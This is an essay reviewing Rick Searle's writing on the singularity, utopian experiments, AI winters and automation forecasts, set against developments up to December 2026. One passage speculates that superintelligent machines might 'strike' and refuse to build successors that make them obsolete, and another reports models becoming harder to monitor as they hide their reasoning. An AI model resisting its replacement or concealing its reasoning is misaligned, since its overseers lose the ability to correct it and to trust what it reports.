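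His comparison with utopia is also uneven. He wrote that singularitarians' insistence that their movement is not utopian is the best sign that it is, but by that reasoning any movement that denied being utopian would be utopian. Better evidence is what they predict, which includes immortality, abundance for all and an all-knowing intelligence. By 2014, however, Searle was defending utopias, so calling the movement utopian was no longer a criticism by itself. In the contest forum he distinguished a utopianism aware of its limits from the "unconscious utopianism" of ideologies that claim to have uncovered the direction of history.

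A year after taking up Jaron Lanier's comparison of AI with a priesthood, Searle argued in *The Revenge of the Pagans* (2015) that singularitarians had inherited their goals from popular Christianity. When he pointed this out to them, they usually answered "who cares?", because they expected technology to deliver what religion had only promised. That answer is reasonable, since a prediction with religious origins can still come true. Searle replied that inherited assumptions need checking, and he chose to check the assumption that there will be a single superintelligence, just as Christianity has a single God.

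Searle could not see how the first superintelligent machine would stop all its rivals. He thought a balance of power was more likely, as in ecology or international relations, with many competitors in different niches and none able or willing to destroy the rest. The usual argument for a single winner is based on speed, not theology. If machines improve themselves fast enough, a lead of a few months could become unbeatable. Searle's forecast therefore depends on how sudden the intelligence explosion would be, and we can't determine that by comparing gods.

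The essay takes its hero from Ovid, the Roman poet whose *Metamorphoses* tells of people who become animals, plants or each other. Searle preferred this picture of endless transformation to a Christian end of history, and doubted that an individual self could last through the vast stretches of time immortality implies. He also wrote that, if humanity survives, it seems "almost inevitable" that people will one day share thoughts directly. When considering a long enough period, he seems to have reasoned much as Kelly does.

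### Small utopias and competition

Searle wanted societies to choose which technologies to accept, and to test ways of living with them. Most of the practical detail is in text he cut from the contest essay for length and posted in the forum. He proposed a research budget for social innovation, to fund small communities with unusual forms of government, economy or technology. Some might be self-sufficient cities in deserts or the Arctic, while others might try a 35-hour week, near-zero carbon emissions or alternatives to prison. People could visit or move in, and the wider society could copy whatever worked. He wrote that almost all the experiments would fail, and that this was nearly the point, because a small failure does little damage. When a reader called Ajay took him to mean that individuals define their own utopias, Searle answered that communities do so as well.

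Such experiments could teach a country something about working hours, though the volunteers would not be typical citizens. The experiments are much less suited to the technologies that worried Searle most, because a village that does without advanced AI can't show what would happen to a country that did the same while its rivals used it.

Searle admitted that public funding for his experiments would look utopian in the bad sense. In 2012 he wrote that he had no idea how people might choose their technology reflectively, and that although a democratic method might be possible, he was "pretty pessimistic that it will work". His claim that Kurzweil does not believe in regulating technology is too strong. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil supports giving up particular dangerous capabilities and opposes only broad bans, which he thinks would drive the work underground.

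Competition is the most serious obstacle to Searle's remedy, and Vinge (1993) had described it in a paper that Searle recommended to his readers. Vinge concluded that superhuman intelligence would come if it was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else develops it first. Nye's example of Japan fits this argument well. Japan could neglect its guns while it was at peace and largely closed to foreigners, but American warships arrived in 1853 and ended that isolation.

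Different countries have sometimes restrained the same technology. Many prohibit the genetic engineering of babies, one of the thresholds Searle named, and China imprisoned the scientist who in 2018 announced the first gene-edited children. But edited babies offered no state a quick advantage over its rivals, whereas AI offers military and commercial gains almost at once.

Events in 2026 offered evidence for both sides. In February the AI company Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and its critics were still citing that decision in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A determinist would expect this, because a firm that stops alone falls behind rivals that carry on. On the other side, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that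 would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let it require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. That is close to the democratic choice Searle hoped for, and it would apply to all competing American firms. However, none of the three is law, and an American statute would not by itself bind developers in China.

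## What did Searle grant about AI, and how have his expectations held up?

In November 2014, in "Is AI a Myth?", Searle estimated that machines were nearly seventy years away from matching people. The estimate matters because democratic control of technology takes time to build. He never claimed that such machines were impossible, and he conceded a good deal to the people he criticised.

In the Koestler essay on Utopia or Dystopia, Searle wrote that dismissing singularitarians as kooks addicted to science fiction would be a "colossal mistake". He called Kurzweil a genius inventor and compared the movement to Koestler's mystic-scientists, such as Pythagoras and Kepler, who did great science for spiritual reasons.

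He went further in *Could more than one singularity happen at the same time?*, a response to the economist James Miller's book *Singularity Rising* (2012). Searle described himself as "deeply, deeply skeptical" but said he had no idea whether the predicted technology was possible, and that it seemed more plausible the further ahead he looked. He again objected that singularitarians would risk humanity for their own immortality.

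Miller had argued that there are many routes to greater-than-human intelligence, including better computers and genetic enhancement, and that they are unlikely all to fail. For example, if four independent routes each had a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76 percent. Real routes are not independent, because a shared gap in the understanding of intelligence could block several at once. Searle didn't dispute Miller's argument but extended it, imagining that China might pursue genetic enhancement while Japan, short of workers, built robots.

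### The argument of "Is AI a Myth?"

Most of "Is AI a Myth?" reports other people's views. Several well-known figures had criticised the excitement about AI that autumn. They objected to claims about existing systems, and Searle stressed that none of them believed in some spiritual ingredient that machines must lack. The philosopher Alva Noë, for example, compared Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to a clock, which keeps time without knowing what time it is. Searle called this an old criticism, though not necessarily a wrong one, and gave more space to two others.

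Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher, warned against describing AI in terms of the brain. He said that understanding the deep principles of neuroscience would take decades or even centuries, and that nobody yet knew how neurons store information or what rules they follow. Searle concluded that "neural nets" are cartoons of real brains, and worried that people who took the metaphor literally might mistake a digital assistant for a friend. But in a comment a few days later, he linked to a report that deep learning and the brain might share a common logic, and said this would count against Jordan if it proved correct.

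In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) made a more political argument. He praised the techniques but thought presenting them as a new form of life did harm. His main example was translation. Researchers tried for three decades to find a compact set of rules that would turn one language into another, and failed. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere got translation to work by matching phrases against a huge collection of human translations. But slang and current events change daily, so the software needs fresh examples every day from millions of translators, who receive nothing for them and mostly don't know they are helping.

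Lanier rejected the common comparison between workers displaced by technology and the makers of buggy whips, which nobody needed once cars replaced carriages. He argued that translation software still depends on translators, even as their pay collapses, and that talk of an intelligent machine hides their contribution. He compared this to religions in which people laboured for a god while the priests got the benefits.

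Lanier's economic argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is intelligent. Even if a system that learned from unpaid people went on to do things none of them could, his complaint about payment would still apply.

Searle adopted Lanier's warning about AI winters, periods when inflated promises fail and funding collapses. He described such a collapse as reinforcing itself, because ridicule drives away the best researchers and attracts cranks, who scare off the remaining funders. He mentioned only the winter of the 1980s, but a reader pointed out an earlier case. In the mid-1960s, the US government cut its funding for research on translating Russian by computer when good results kept failing to arrive. Searle thought another winter this century was as likely as not.

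If no AI winter came, Searle expected gradual improvement over the next half-century, until machines could do "perhaps the majority" of human occupations. He expected this to weaken the middle class and help restore oligarchy as the dominant form of society, well before any superintelligence. His prediction about jobs seems to conflict with Lanier's claim that the machines still depend on human workers. Both can be true if a few people's work is enough to train a system that replaces many, but Searle did not say so explicitly.

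### Minds, explosions and unintelligible theories

Searle agreed with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), that people would want to control human-level machines. He also agreed that a machine could be intelligent without being conscious. In the comments under "Is AI a Myth?", he defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and gave bee colonies and immune systems as examples of intelligent behaviour without consciousness. He therefore differs from critics who think a machine's lack of understanding limits what it can do.

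Searle thought that a superintelligence without consciousness would be less threatening than some feared, because its internal picture of the world would not fully match the real one. He wrote that the main danger would be people hacking it. But such mismatches could also make a capable system more dangerous, since it might do great harm without recognising it.

In another comment under the essay, Searle wrote that he did not believe in the singularity as an "intelligence explosion". He gave no reason there, but in his response to Miller he asked why a superintelligent machine would willingly build the successor that made it obsolete, and suggested that a "strike" by such machines might end the singularity. Good's argument does require each generation to be willing as well as able to design the next. But a machine might improve itself instead of building a rival, or might have no wish to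 survive. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, on human instructions, and so helps to build its own replacements.

*A Box of a Trillion Souls* also questions uploading. The physicist Stephen Wolfram had imagined a box containing a trillion digitised people. Searle replied that a mind is not a general-purpose computer but something more like a machine built only to play noughts and crosses, with a shape fixed by its own history. This fails as an argument against simulation, because a general-purpose computer can simulate a special-purpose one. His better point is that a person's history may contain too much physical detail for any simulation to compress without losing the person.

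Searle worried more about science that nobody could understand than about an intelligence explosion. He took the idea from Tyler Cowen, whose book *Average Is Over* he reviewed in *2040’s America will be like 1840’s Britain, with robots?* Chess programs already made winning moves that baffled experts, and Cowen expected machines to produce scientific theories that were similarly hard to understand. Searle feared the political effects. He regarded science as the only picture of the world that everyone can share, and thought that losing it would encourage superstition and conspiracy theories.

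This worry now looks better founded than it did in 2014. Proof-checking software can verify every step of a machine-written proof, so a theorem can be certain before any person understands why it is true. People can still study a published proof, so it need not stay obscure, but the reasoning behind an answer may be harder to recover. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

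### The year 2083

Searle based his estimate of seventy years on a remark by Bostrom. As Searle reported it, Bostrom had said that top AI researchers gave a 90 percent probability of human-level machine intelligence "between 2075 and 2090". Searle averaged the two years, rounded up to 2083, and concluded that this was 69 years away. He thought this was "plenty long enough" to decide what human-level intelligence means and how to control it. He added that even Lanier expected humanlike machines by around 2100.

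The best-known survey of this kind is Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which collected 170 replies in 2012 and 2013. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. These are the median answers for all respondents and for those among the hundred most-cited AI researchers.

| Probability of human-level AI | All respondents | Most-cited researchers |
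|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2024 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2050 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2070 |

Searle therefore treated a date by which experts were nearly certain as the date they expected. The 50 percent dates were 33 to 43 years earlier than his date of 2083, which left only 26 to 36 years to prepare. A cautious planner would also have looked at the 10 percent dates, which were eight to ten years away.

The essay also contains two forecasts for almost the same event. Searle put human-level machines at 2083, but his half-century of gradual improvement ends in 2064, when machines might do most occupations. The survey defined human-level AI in nearly the same way. His own forecast, if no AI winter intervened, was therefore about nineteen years earlier than the one he borrowed. In his review of Cowen, he had also called technological prediction beyond a limited horizon "a fool's game."

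### His later essays

Searle returned to automation in *The debate between the economists and the technologists, who wins?*, a discussion of Martin Ford's book *Rise of the Robots* (2015). The journalist John Markoff had argued that progress in computing was slowing, since the price of a transistor had stopped falling, and that machines had made no breakthrough in planning or thinking. Ford replied that better software and chip designs could sustain progress, and that programs could run on large remote computers rather than having to fit inside a person-sized machine. Searle found Ford persuasive about what machines would eventually do, but called his case premature. He wrote that the statistics clearly showed rising inequality and the decline of unions, but not unemployment caused by technology.

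In an essay on the philosopher John Gray, Searle wrote that the "big surprise" of recent AI was that machines could match or exceed people at some tasks without general intelligence. He expected the next few decades to bring semi-autonomous machines under human control more than fully autonomous ones. In "The Sofalarity is Near", which looks further ahead, he guessed that most human labour would become superfluous and that this would not take centuries. He doubted that creative work would remain a refuge, because computers were already composing convincing music.

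By the time Searle wrote *Crushing the Stack*, which discusses a book from 2018, he had turned from future minds to the companies that run existing software. He rejected the idea that Google's and Facebook's products had "cosmic" importance, and wanted democratic regulation of them. He took seriously, but did not endorse, a proposal for bots to vote on people's behalf, conceding that a bot that followed organisations he trusted might cast a better-informed vote than he would. His emphasis changes in these essays, but he does not withdraw his earlier doubts, and none of the essays deals with the chatbots that spread from late 2022.

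### Comparison with December 2026

No AI winter has come. Investment "remains strong", according to Gartner (2026), a consultancy, although the returns are uneven. This is weak evidence against Searle's forecast, which covered the whole century. If a winter had a 50 percent chance of occurring between 2014 and 2100, with the risk spread evenly, the chance of avoiding one for the first twelve years was 0.5^(12/86), or about 91 percent. The scale of spending also means a bust is still possible. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that construction has pushed both Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta into negative free cash flow.

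Searle was wrong to expect gradual improvement. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. An OpenAI model had reached 97.6 percent by September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Software has changed just as quickly. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes translating a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in eleven days, with one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Markoff's point about planning, which Searle reported with some sympathy, no longer holds.

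AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. That is closer to Good's machine that designs machines than Searle expected, but it falls short of an intelligence explosion while people still direct the work and computing power remains scarce. Although an AI can devise better algorithms by thinking, it can't get more chips that way. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains.

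Searle's claim about language is harder to judge because it concerned understanding. In 2014 he wrote that machines were nowhere near self-consciousness, which he thought would require them to grasp what words mean. AI models now hold long conversations and write working programs from instructions in ordinary English. If John Searle's Chinese room argument is right, they still understand none of it. But Rick Searle had adopted a definition of intelligence based on achieving goals, and by that definition their use of language is plainly intelligent.

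His expectation about middle-class work is harder to test. AI, higher interest rates and a correction after heavy pandemic hiring could each reduce white-collar employment, and job totals alone cannot separate their effects.

The evidence on oligarchy is mixed. Five companies account for the $3 trillion in commitments, which fits his fear that a small group would own the machines. But the French company Mistral has published the weights of a trillion-parameter model so that others can run it themselves, according to The Next Web (October 2026). Running it still takes expensive hardware, much of which the same five companies rent out.
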